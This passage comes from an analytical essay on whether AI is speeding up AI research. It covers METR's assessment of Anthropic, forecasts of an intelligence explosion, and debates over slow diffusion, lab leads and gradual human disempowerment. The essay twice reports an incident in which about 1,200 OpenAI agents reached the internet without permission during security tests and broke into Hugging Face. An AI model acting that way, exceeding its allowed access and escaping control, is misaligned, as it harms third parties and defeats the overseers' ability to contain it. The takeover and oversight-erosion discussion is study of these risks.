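| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The third row poses the biggest problem for anyone who wants to rely on the first. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also mentions that the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic's models now score near the top of many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

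The data also bear on whether AI progress jumps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the trend is steeper, with no single leap, when Anthropic's internal models are included. Someone who looks only at public models could instead see one leap with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. An apparent jump can therefore result from when a company chooses to release a model.

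METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the change of pace in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if the pace is 1.9 times its historical level, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that level, since 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. If the pace were actually 1.4 times its historical level, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

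Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the researchers on both sides are very uncertain about how to combine it.

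*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Sceptics would most want to examine this claim, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz accepts the claim but regrets the redaction.

Bot Mutiny also describes the terms on which METR worked. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Salvaggio (2026) is harsher in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He describes METR as having close ties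 to the industry and notes that the report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

Outside access can add detail to a company's public claims. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the speedup could plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

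### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling implies a far larger increase in the researchers' own speed. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast if they used to account for half of progress, or two and a half times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

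Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments has not sped up, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in algorithms, which is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the required increase in labour is roughly tenfold, as though each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from their internal models.

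The agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If AI has raised the pace of progress by a factor of only 1.3, the first two steps give a two- to threefold gain in labour. Other experts seem to think a tenfold gain is still some way off. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) discusses a podcast in which John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI researchers to become ten times as productive in about two years, and Charlie O'Neill expected it in five to ten. Cotra's figure would mean that Anthropic had reached that point within about two months of Lambert's essay, so either the experts mean different things by such a gain or at least one of them is badly wrong.

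If METR is right about both the size and the cause of the acceleration, its result also counts against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. If labour and computing are strong complements, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour can only double the pace at which algorithms improve. Overall progress would then be at most 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as before. AI alone has supposedly made it 1.7 times as fast already, though a company should approach the limit only with infinitely many researchers. But AI may have helped in a way other than adding labour, by choosing experiments that need less computing power, as the best models did on TasteVal. And a true figure of 1.3 would be well below the limit.

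### A threshold that companies could measure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it sets for itself, includes a threshold. By Cotra's account, the company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the plausible cause is AI doing research rather than more computing power. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

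A company could reach that threshold and then stay at double speed for years. An intelligence explosion requires acceleration that sustains itself, meaning that each improvement in AI adds enough research to bring the next one at least as quickly, without extra people or chips. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached this level, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

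The answer depends partly on how a company divides its research budget. When AI becomes twice as efficient, money spent on running AI systems as researchers buys twice as much research, but a human salary buys no more than before unless AI also makes that person more productive. The share of the budget that goes to people or experiments therefore mattered so much when Jaffe and Sherburn applied *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to their TasteVal results. Companies do not publish this breakdown, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report it.

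The standard model gives a rough estimate of what the threshold requires. If r is 1.39, as in the seventeen-month example, effective research labour has to grow by about 65 percent each time software quality doubles, or the percentage rate of progress falls. Full automation more than meets this requirement, because labour doubles whenever quality does. Under partial automation, the 65 percent increase has to come from gains in AI assistance.

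Anthropic's reported productivity gains rose from fourfold in April to about twelvefold in November. If both figures are comparable and correct, effective labour tripled in seven months. If software quality doubled every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume for the start of an explosion, it doubled about one and a half times in that period, and each doubling came with about 100 percent more labour, well above the threshold. If software was improving twice as fast, there were about three doublings, each with about 42 percent more labour, which is below the threshold. Anthropic could therefore be on either side of the threshold, depending on how fast its software was improving, which is uncertain. The productivity figures are also self-reports of the kind that METR distrusts.

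This threshold is real, and companies could measure it, but it is much less dramatic than the one in the takeover story. Two companies with the same model could be on opposite sides of it because one spends more on people or needs larger experiments, so it is not a level of ability. A company could also fall back below it if ideas became harder to find. Crossing it causes no abrupt change. If the loop is barely self-sustaining, so that each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by 3.5 percent, then starting from 4.5 months per doubling, ten doublings would take more than three years and leave progress only about 40 percent faster. Progress speeds up quickly only if the company gets well past the threshold, and even that would not by itself determine whether rivals keep up or people stay in charge.

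### Delegation and friction

Narayanan, who helped run the study of the rejected AI papers, responded to Anthropic's automation chart in September. He thinks people read far too much into it. He distinguishes delegating a task from automating it, and automating a task from automating a whole process. In his view, automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress, and faster progress isn't necessarily recursive self-improvement, let alone an intelligence explosion.

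Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would rise sharply and companies would no longer need engineers. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects the same when the line for supervised research approaches 100 percent. He argues that even if AI did every task people can specify, people would still do the essential, hard-to-describe work between those tasks.

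Narayanan also worries about science in general. Individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. If everyone relies on similar models, their ideas may grow more alike. Researchers notice their own productivity at once but can recognise real progress only in hindsight, so a company might work hard for years in the wrong direction. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will happen to companies that hand research to AI.

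METR's assessment, published weeks later, weakens one step in this argument. Anthropic delegated more, and its models did improve faster, at least on the tasks that benchmarks cover. Narayanan's other distinctions hold up better, because a faster pace doesn't show that people have left the process or that the pace will keep rising. He also considers the human bottleneck desirable because it gives people chances to exercise oversight. He thinks a closed loop without people is a better target for regulation than computing power.

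In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already improves AI but expects so much friction that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. He doubts three assumptions in the usual story of self-improvement: that the loop is closed, that each round brings larger gains than the last, and that nothing is lost along the way.

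Lambert argues from how companies build models. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts text, but people don't always find a model with a better score more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse in other ways. Adding agents brings diminishing returns. Companies also compete internally and externally for money and chips, and AI can help much less with that.

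Anthropic's numbers fit this picture rather well. Its engineers ship eight times as much code and AI handles a quarter of its research work with little supervision, but the models improve only about twice as fast. Much of the extra activity evidently doesn't make the models better. Still, a lossy loop that doubles the pace of progress matters a great deal, and Lambert agrees that the next few years will bring momentous and destabilising change.

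In his September update, he kept his view but said he was highly uncertain. He expects AI to soon make designing and testing experiments ten times faster, but not forming hypotheses, and he thinks human understanding will limit the pace. He doubts that companies preparing to go public can keep devoting the same share of their growing computing power to research. If he learned that AI had produced a fundamental and imaginative breakthrough, he would expect something less predictable.

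Salvaggio applies the objection about checkable tasks to METR's measure, since a computer can mark the answers to most of the tests. He accepts that the gains are real, but does not think they show progress in the rest of a researcher's work. Every loop of self-improvement needs a signal to replace human judgement, and he thinks models cannot yet produce one as good for all parts of the work. METR itself says that the link between its benchmarks and broader abilities is uncertain. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life".

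### How forecasters answered

Proponents reply that the sceptics' expectations have already been wrong once, though Lifland and colleagues admit that their own model was too. In August, even the version with the shortest timeline gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the actual speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that some of the same forecasters wrote and that many readers had dismissed as too fast.

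Lifland and colleagues also answer the objection that one doubling does not prove a runaway process. METR compared only two slopes, and the change between them could be a one-time boost that will level off or the start of a steady climb. They therefore made one forecast that extends the current pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and still found that AI could replace a company's whole research staff by the end of 2027. Their other methods, which include extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels and its staff's reports of productivity, give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. They estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

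This is a serious reply, because it requires only that the pace hold. But the methods are not independent. They all start from data about Anthropic, much of it from the company itself, and they all assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over, which sceptics deny. If the zero at Level 5 reflects a different kind of work, increases at lower levels are a poor guide to when that figure will rise.

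Many people nevertheless changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several forecasts that moved to earlier dates after the assessment, and notes that many sceptics did not change their views. A third measurement in a year would be more informative than the present one. If the pace were still about double, Lambert's friction would look like the better description. If it had doubled again without a matching rise in computing power, it would be hard to deny that the gains were producing further gains.

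### What AI researchers believe

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

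The interviewees agreed on the early stages, in which AI goes from assisting programmers to doing research on its own, but disagreed about what follows. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. In sixteen interviews, people doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Computing power came up as a possible constraint in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. AI was also weakest at this in the controlled tests of 2026.

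One participant described a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can judge its own answers well enough that progress is no longer limited by human time. This resembles the critical threshold in the original claim. Another participant, who works at one of the companies, rejected the "all or nothing" view and thought self-improvement was already happening gradually.

The interviews suggest why the two groups differ. People who believe strongly in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, which depend on investors and so have an incentive to make large promises. Academics work in a culture that values criticism, after decades in which AI failed to deliver. One participant said that an academic who raises the subject risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers argue that they have seen earlier objections fail firsthand.

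The sample is small, and Field and colleagues did not choose it at random. People who agree to an hour's interview about intelligence explosions may take them more seriously than people who decline. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

People inside AI companies have sounded more alarmed recently. In September 2026, Lambert wrote that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were quickly revising their expectations of how fast AI would progress and how dangerous it would be. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued the same month that AI was increasingly building its own next generation and called on the industry to slow down. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had said earlier that it would slow or pause only if rival companies verifiably did the same. Part of the background is an incident, described by Chan and colleagues, in which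 about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents got onto the internet without permission during security tests and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

That incident concerns control, and someone could be alarmed by it without expecting progress to accelerate. Lambert thinks the culture of the companies and of San Francisco amplifies every worry about AI, and that watching thousands of agents at work has made anxious people more anxious. He concedes that they may also have seen frightening breakthroughs that the public hasn't. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

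Commercial incentives are also mixed. A company about to sell shares gains from seeming close to superintelligence, but it is less clear that it gains from a chief executive who wants the whole industry to slow down. In August, Anthropic said more firmly in public than in its private report that the speed-up was below a factor of two, although a higher figure would have been more likely to impress investors. The company also had a reason to keep the figure below two, because its own policy sets a threshold there. Insiders' estimates of the pace of progress in 2026 were closer to METR's result than most outside forecasters' estimates were, though METR had to rely on the company's data.

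The three guests on the podcast that Lambert discusses also estimated when AI would surpass top human experts at all computer-based work, including projects that last for years. Schulman said three to four years, and O'Neill said five to ten. Beren Millidge expected it to take about five years in the areas that AI companies concentrate on, and possibly longer elsewhere. None of these forecasts is about a threshold in the sense of the original claim, since AI could reach and pass the human level while staying on the existing trend. Lambert doubts that AI will pass that level at a definite moment, because its abilities are uneven and do not match the mix of skills that human jobs require.

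In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate he hosted in November, Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of computer chess, how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said more than 50 percent, and Erdil said about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so his estimate does not come from a general belief that AI will soon do everything. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that even 20 percent is high enough to need a plan.

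## From capability to control of events

If Kokotajlo is right and AI more competent than any human expert exists before 2029, companies, courts, hospitals and armies would still be using whatever they had adopted by then, and mostly the same people would be in charge of them. An AI could be that capable without deciding what happens in the world. Whether it would do so is a question of concentration and control, and the evidence comes more from workplaces and national accounts than from benchmarks.

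### Why transformation could take decades

The best-known argument that this step will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They reject a fast takeoff and expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, while people and organisations keep control. They present this as the median outcome and also as advice on how to treat AI.

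Their argument divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns the methods into products. In the adoption stage, people and companies decide whether to use the products. Diffusion, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the essay, consists of the changes in working methods, organisations, laws and norms that adoption requires. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan identifies an obstacle at each stage: researchers concentrate on popular ideas, capable models make unreliable products, users need time to learn, and organisations need time to reorganise. Self-improving AI would speed up invention, but the later stages would still be limited by how fast people can change.

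Progress is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Second Thoughts repeats the essay's example of a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The essay also contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Cars learned in a similar loop, in which better driving brought better data, but this took more than two decades because nobody could let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads.

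The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. In its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs far more data than people do, which may not be true of later systems.

That answers the point about learning but not the one about proving safety. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per hundred million miles. A new kind of driver would have to cover about three hundred million miles without a fatal crash to establish with 95 percent confidence, on that record alone, that it was at least as safe. A system that learns faster would need just as many miles, although a larger fleet would cover them sooner and a regulator might accept other evidence.

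### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Electricity is the usual historical example of slow adoption. Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Devine (1983) found that electric motors supplied 78 percent of it in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first generating station.

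Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economist Paul David's explanation. Owners had working plants designed for steam or water power, and scrapping them was unprofitable. At first many replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the central shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The large gains came in the 1920s, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor around the work.

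The comparison explains how an excellent technology can have little effect for a generation. It is less clear that AI must take as long to have an effect. A dynamo could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI system can rewrite old software, draft new procedures and train the staff. People can also start using a new model the day it is released, without any building work. The lesson for AI therefore depends a good deal on how much of the forty-year delay came from replacing shafts and belts, and how much from owners who saw no reason to change.

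### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence is the right thing to measure, and focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Pope, they attribute humanity's rise to what people have accumulated, above all technology, rather than to better brains. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. For example, it cannot remove a legal requirement or obtain a trade secret by improving its own design.

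oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that intelligence still helps to win power. The most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent, she grants, but they hire intelligent people. An AI with goals and money could hire both people and other AIs. Intelligence is then necessary for that sort of power without being enough for it.

A second part of the argument is that superhuman intelligence may bring limited gains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people at few real-world tasks, because elections and markets involve so much chance that good human forecasters already predict them about as well as possible. They predicted that AI would not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams.

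So far the prediction has barely held. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The people led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. If people are near the limit of forecasting ability, AI should stop gaining on them at about this level. A clear AI lead over the next few rounds would show that the limit applied only to humans.

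Even an AI that forecasts wars better than any analyst needs someone to act on its forecasts, so its skill alone would not give it power. Radiology shows how large the gap between capability and power can be. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training new ones. Narayanan's slides show the profession projected to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

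### More code, slightly more software

AI has spread furthest in programming, so the effects of diffusion should be easiest to see there. In 2026 two large studies measured how much more programmers produce with AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told them to double their output within a year, measured in accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The company paid for AI coding tools without limits, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

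The company reached its target in the tenth month, though little changed when the order went out. A typical developer produced 12 percent more pull requests on starting to use AI, and the gain grew with practice. Under the strictest controls, He and colleagues attribute a 1.5-fold rise to AI use. The added changes were larger than before, so the developers were not splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours account for at most a fifth of the rise. However, developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

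The pattern inside the company resembles the history of factories. Gains were largest in codebases the company had started since 2022 and barely visible in the oldest ones. Three much-praised models were released during the study, but they made no clear difference to how much AI users gained. However, AI went from writing almost none of the company's pull requests to writing about 90 percent of them in under two years, much faster than electrification spread across an economy.

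Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the same effect in finished software. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the estimated increase for a developer who has adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised.

| What the developer produces | Increase |
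| --- | --- |
| Saved changes to code ("commits") | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Released versions of software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but how much people use them has not increased. The share of new apps with hardly any users went up.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Under the formula that gave the earlier limits for computing power and labour, with this elasticity and equal weights, a 2.8-fold rise in code raises output by 24 percent, and an unlimited rise raises it by only 26 percent. Beyond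 the 2.8-fold rise, better programming by AI would add almost nothing, and further gains would have to come from the human stages.

The company in the other study shows how that can happen. As pull requests multiplied, each reviewer handled about twice as many. Within months, automated reviewers were covering more of the changes than people were, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Developers did not have to undo or repair changes more often than before. Human review was a real bottleneck, but it depended partly on how much checking the company chose to keep, and the company changed that choice without anybody announcing it.

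### What national output can and cannot show

The effects on the whole US economy are smaller still. Jason Furman, a former head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 percent. The boom is among the largest the country has seen in peacetime, but most of the money goes on imports. The total is about 0.6 percent if it includes the spending that comes from higher share prices. Furman calls the signs that AI has made work more productive "debatable and not large".

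These figures show that AI has not yet transformed the economy. They are a poor measure of how useful AI is, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever uses its computers. They also leave out much of what people get from cheap or free software, and they lag behind what the newest models can do. If companies take a year to put a new model to work, the economy of late 2026 reflects the models of late 2025, which at the recent pace of progress could complete tasks only a sixteenth as long as the late 2026 models can.

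Slow growth today is also compatible with very different futures. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by then. In the middle scenario, output rises by 8 percent and the number of people in cognitive jobs falls by 4 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

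A hypothetical path to something like the extreme case shows why present data cannot exclude it. Suppose AI's contribution to yearly growth doubles every year and reaches 12 percentage points in 2030. In 2026 it would be three-quarters of a point, which economists could easily miss among ordinary fluctuations. By 2028 it would be three points, which would be unmistakable. Output data are therefore poor early evidence but would become good evidence within about two years, provided that AI affects the economy before it affects anything more important.

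Yudkowsky denies that condition because he expects ordinary growth until a catastrophe. In May, Thompson observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that average growth and unemployment below 5 percent seemed to fit the idea of AI as a normal technology, but those figures fit Yudkowsky's forecast equally well.

### Fast users, and laboratories that need no customers

The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI has spread unusually fast. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, and that a chatbot costs much less to try than a computer did in the 1980s. oliviahelens objects that such surveys miss companies' automated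 use of AI and probably the heaviest users. The survey is also old, and a 2026 figure cited by He and colleagues puts daily use of AI among software developers at over 70 percent.

The two sides measure the use of AI differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a technology, from diffusion, which depends on how long people use the technology and for what. For example, nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, less than 1 percent of its users chose one on a given day.

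The distinction is sound, and it makes headline user numbers weak evidence of change. But averages may be the wrong measure. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious hospitals. In its scenario, only AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matter much. Few rules delay the laboratories, and they know the tools better than anyone. The project reports that in 2025 half of the government employees in one survey used AI at least several times a week, and that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

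This reply succeeds for acceleration. A model can help build its successor without outside customers, so the slow reorganisation of hospitals and law firms doesn't affect that work. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such help already matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of risk has a gap. They write that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own security tests, before any customer had adopted them. The incident was far from a takeover, but it shows that a system can act on the world from inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

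By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were treating the obstacles to AI's effects as a starting point for reform. If clinical trials hold back new medicines, they ask whether simulation or better-designed agencies could speed up testing. The question is sensible, but it means the original essay's authors would like to raise some of the speed limits it describes.

### What a four-month lead is worth

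The AI Futures Project expects a laboratory with superintelligence to get past the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. In the strongest form of this idea, the lead is so large that whoever holds it could ignore everyone else's institutions. No one knows how large a lead that would take, but the size of a lead can be worked out in terms of progress.

Epoch AI put the best open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. That gap is small at today's pace, but if progress were ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, open models would be behind by as much progress as now takes forty months. The table converts the lag into two measures used earlier. It assumes that each year's worth of progress at today's pace cuts the cost of a given result thirteenfold, and that each three months' worth doubles the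 length of tasks AI can complete.

| Pace of progress | Four months hold | Leader's cost advantage | Leader's advantage in task length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's | 4 months | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| Twice today's | 8 months | 5.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Five times | 20 months | 72 times | 100 times |
| Ten times | 40 months | 5,200 times | 10,000 times |

GPT-4 was the best public model forty months before December 2026. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time more than seventy times as efficiently as GPT-4. A developer with the lead in the last row would be like one that has today's models while everyone else has GPT-4.

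Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how fast the followers move. Suppose the leader jumps to ten times today's pace, and the followers do the same four months later, when they reach the level at which the leader sped up. By then the leader is ahead by forty months of today's progress, and the gap stays there. If the followers cannot speed up, perhaps because they lack the chips to run enough automated researchers, the gap grows by nine months of today's progress every month. A permanent lead therefore depends at least as much on keeping rivals from accelerating as on accelerating first.

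The starting figure of four months may be too low or too high. It is based on released models, and the leading laboratories keep stronger ones to themselves, so their true lead over open developers could be longer. A closed laboratory's lead over the next one, which is the more serious rival, could be much shorter. Followers also learn from the leader's public models, so a company that stopped releasing its best systems might pull further ahead for that reason alone. Reaching ten times today's pace would also take about seventeen months in the example based on Chan and colleagues' model, and rivals and governments could see at least some of what was happening during that time.

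Even forty months of progress in AI would leave the leader's armies, power stations and factories no further ahead than before, and its rivals would still have theirs. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about 49 months, from 1945 to 1949, and did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had many reasons not to try.

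People who expect a decisive lead reply that a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might design better weapons and break into rivals' computers. That would turn a lead in software into a lead in physical power sooner, especially through cyberattacks, which need no new factories. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the lag figures make an overwhelming lead in AI plausible, but they don't show whether it would be enough to overpower everyone else. If progress is only twice as fast as today, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at today's pace, which is unlikely to be enough.

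### Handing over decisions one at a time

Both sides of this argument mostly picture an AI, or its owner, gaining control against resistance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could instead give control to AI, one useful step after another. This would not require a jump, runaway acceleration or a single leader.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people can vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its ideas. If AI does more and more of this work, institutions lose a reason to take people into account. Each replacement can make sense on its own, because an organisation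 that keeps slower and more expensive humans falls behind competitors that replace them. The systems also affect one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can press governments for rules that suit them, and a government funded by taxes from those companies depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent.

The weak point is the assumption that people would go along with losing their influence. They would still have votes and legal rights, and could use them long before they had lost all influence. In the passage that Second Thoughts quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and overseeing it. They expect the dangers of unsupervised AI to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control", because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to make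 business sense.

That check works only while mistakes are common. Suppose an employee reviews ten AI decisions a day. If one in ten is wrong, the employee catches an error every day and is worth the salary. If one in a thousand is wrong, a hundred working days pass between errors. Few people stay attentive that long, and few companies would keep paying them to, so market forces don't protect people from AI that is reliable enough to make human judgement seem unnecessary. The programmers who approved changes without comment may have been at an early stage of this process, although they may also just have been overworked.

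The idea of AI as a normal technology does not exclude such an outcome. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview with Narayanan and takes it to describe a not-too-distant future in which chief executives can leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. On that reading, the executives would still hold office and sign the documents, but their control would depend on how often they could tell that the AI's advice was wrong, and whether they could ignore it without falling behind competitors who followed their own AI's advice.

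The heads of AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. Axios reported, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some people at Anthropic believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited Dario Amodei's earlier remarks about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued for human control without naming Anthropic.

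According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei rejected the report's implication and called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries out a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story.

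Rivals have obvious reasons to make Anthropic look careless, and a few employees' opinions are not company policy. Amodei's distinction is also fair, because a passenger who lets a car choose the lane has not given up any say in traffic law. But governing consists largely of tasks. Officials assess benefit claims, draft regulations, set hospital priorities and advise ministers, and a government could give each of these jobs to AI as reasonably as a passenger lets a car drive. No single transfer would amount to letting AI govern, and benchmarks and growth figures would not show how much had been handed over in total. A record of how often officials overrule the AI's recommendations, and what happens when they do, would measure this better.

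## Whether society can keep pace

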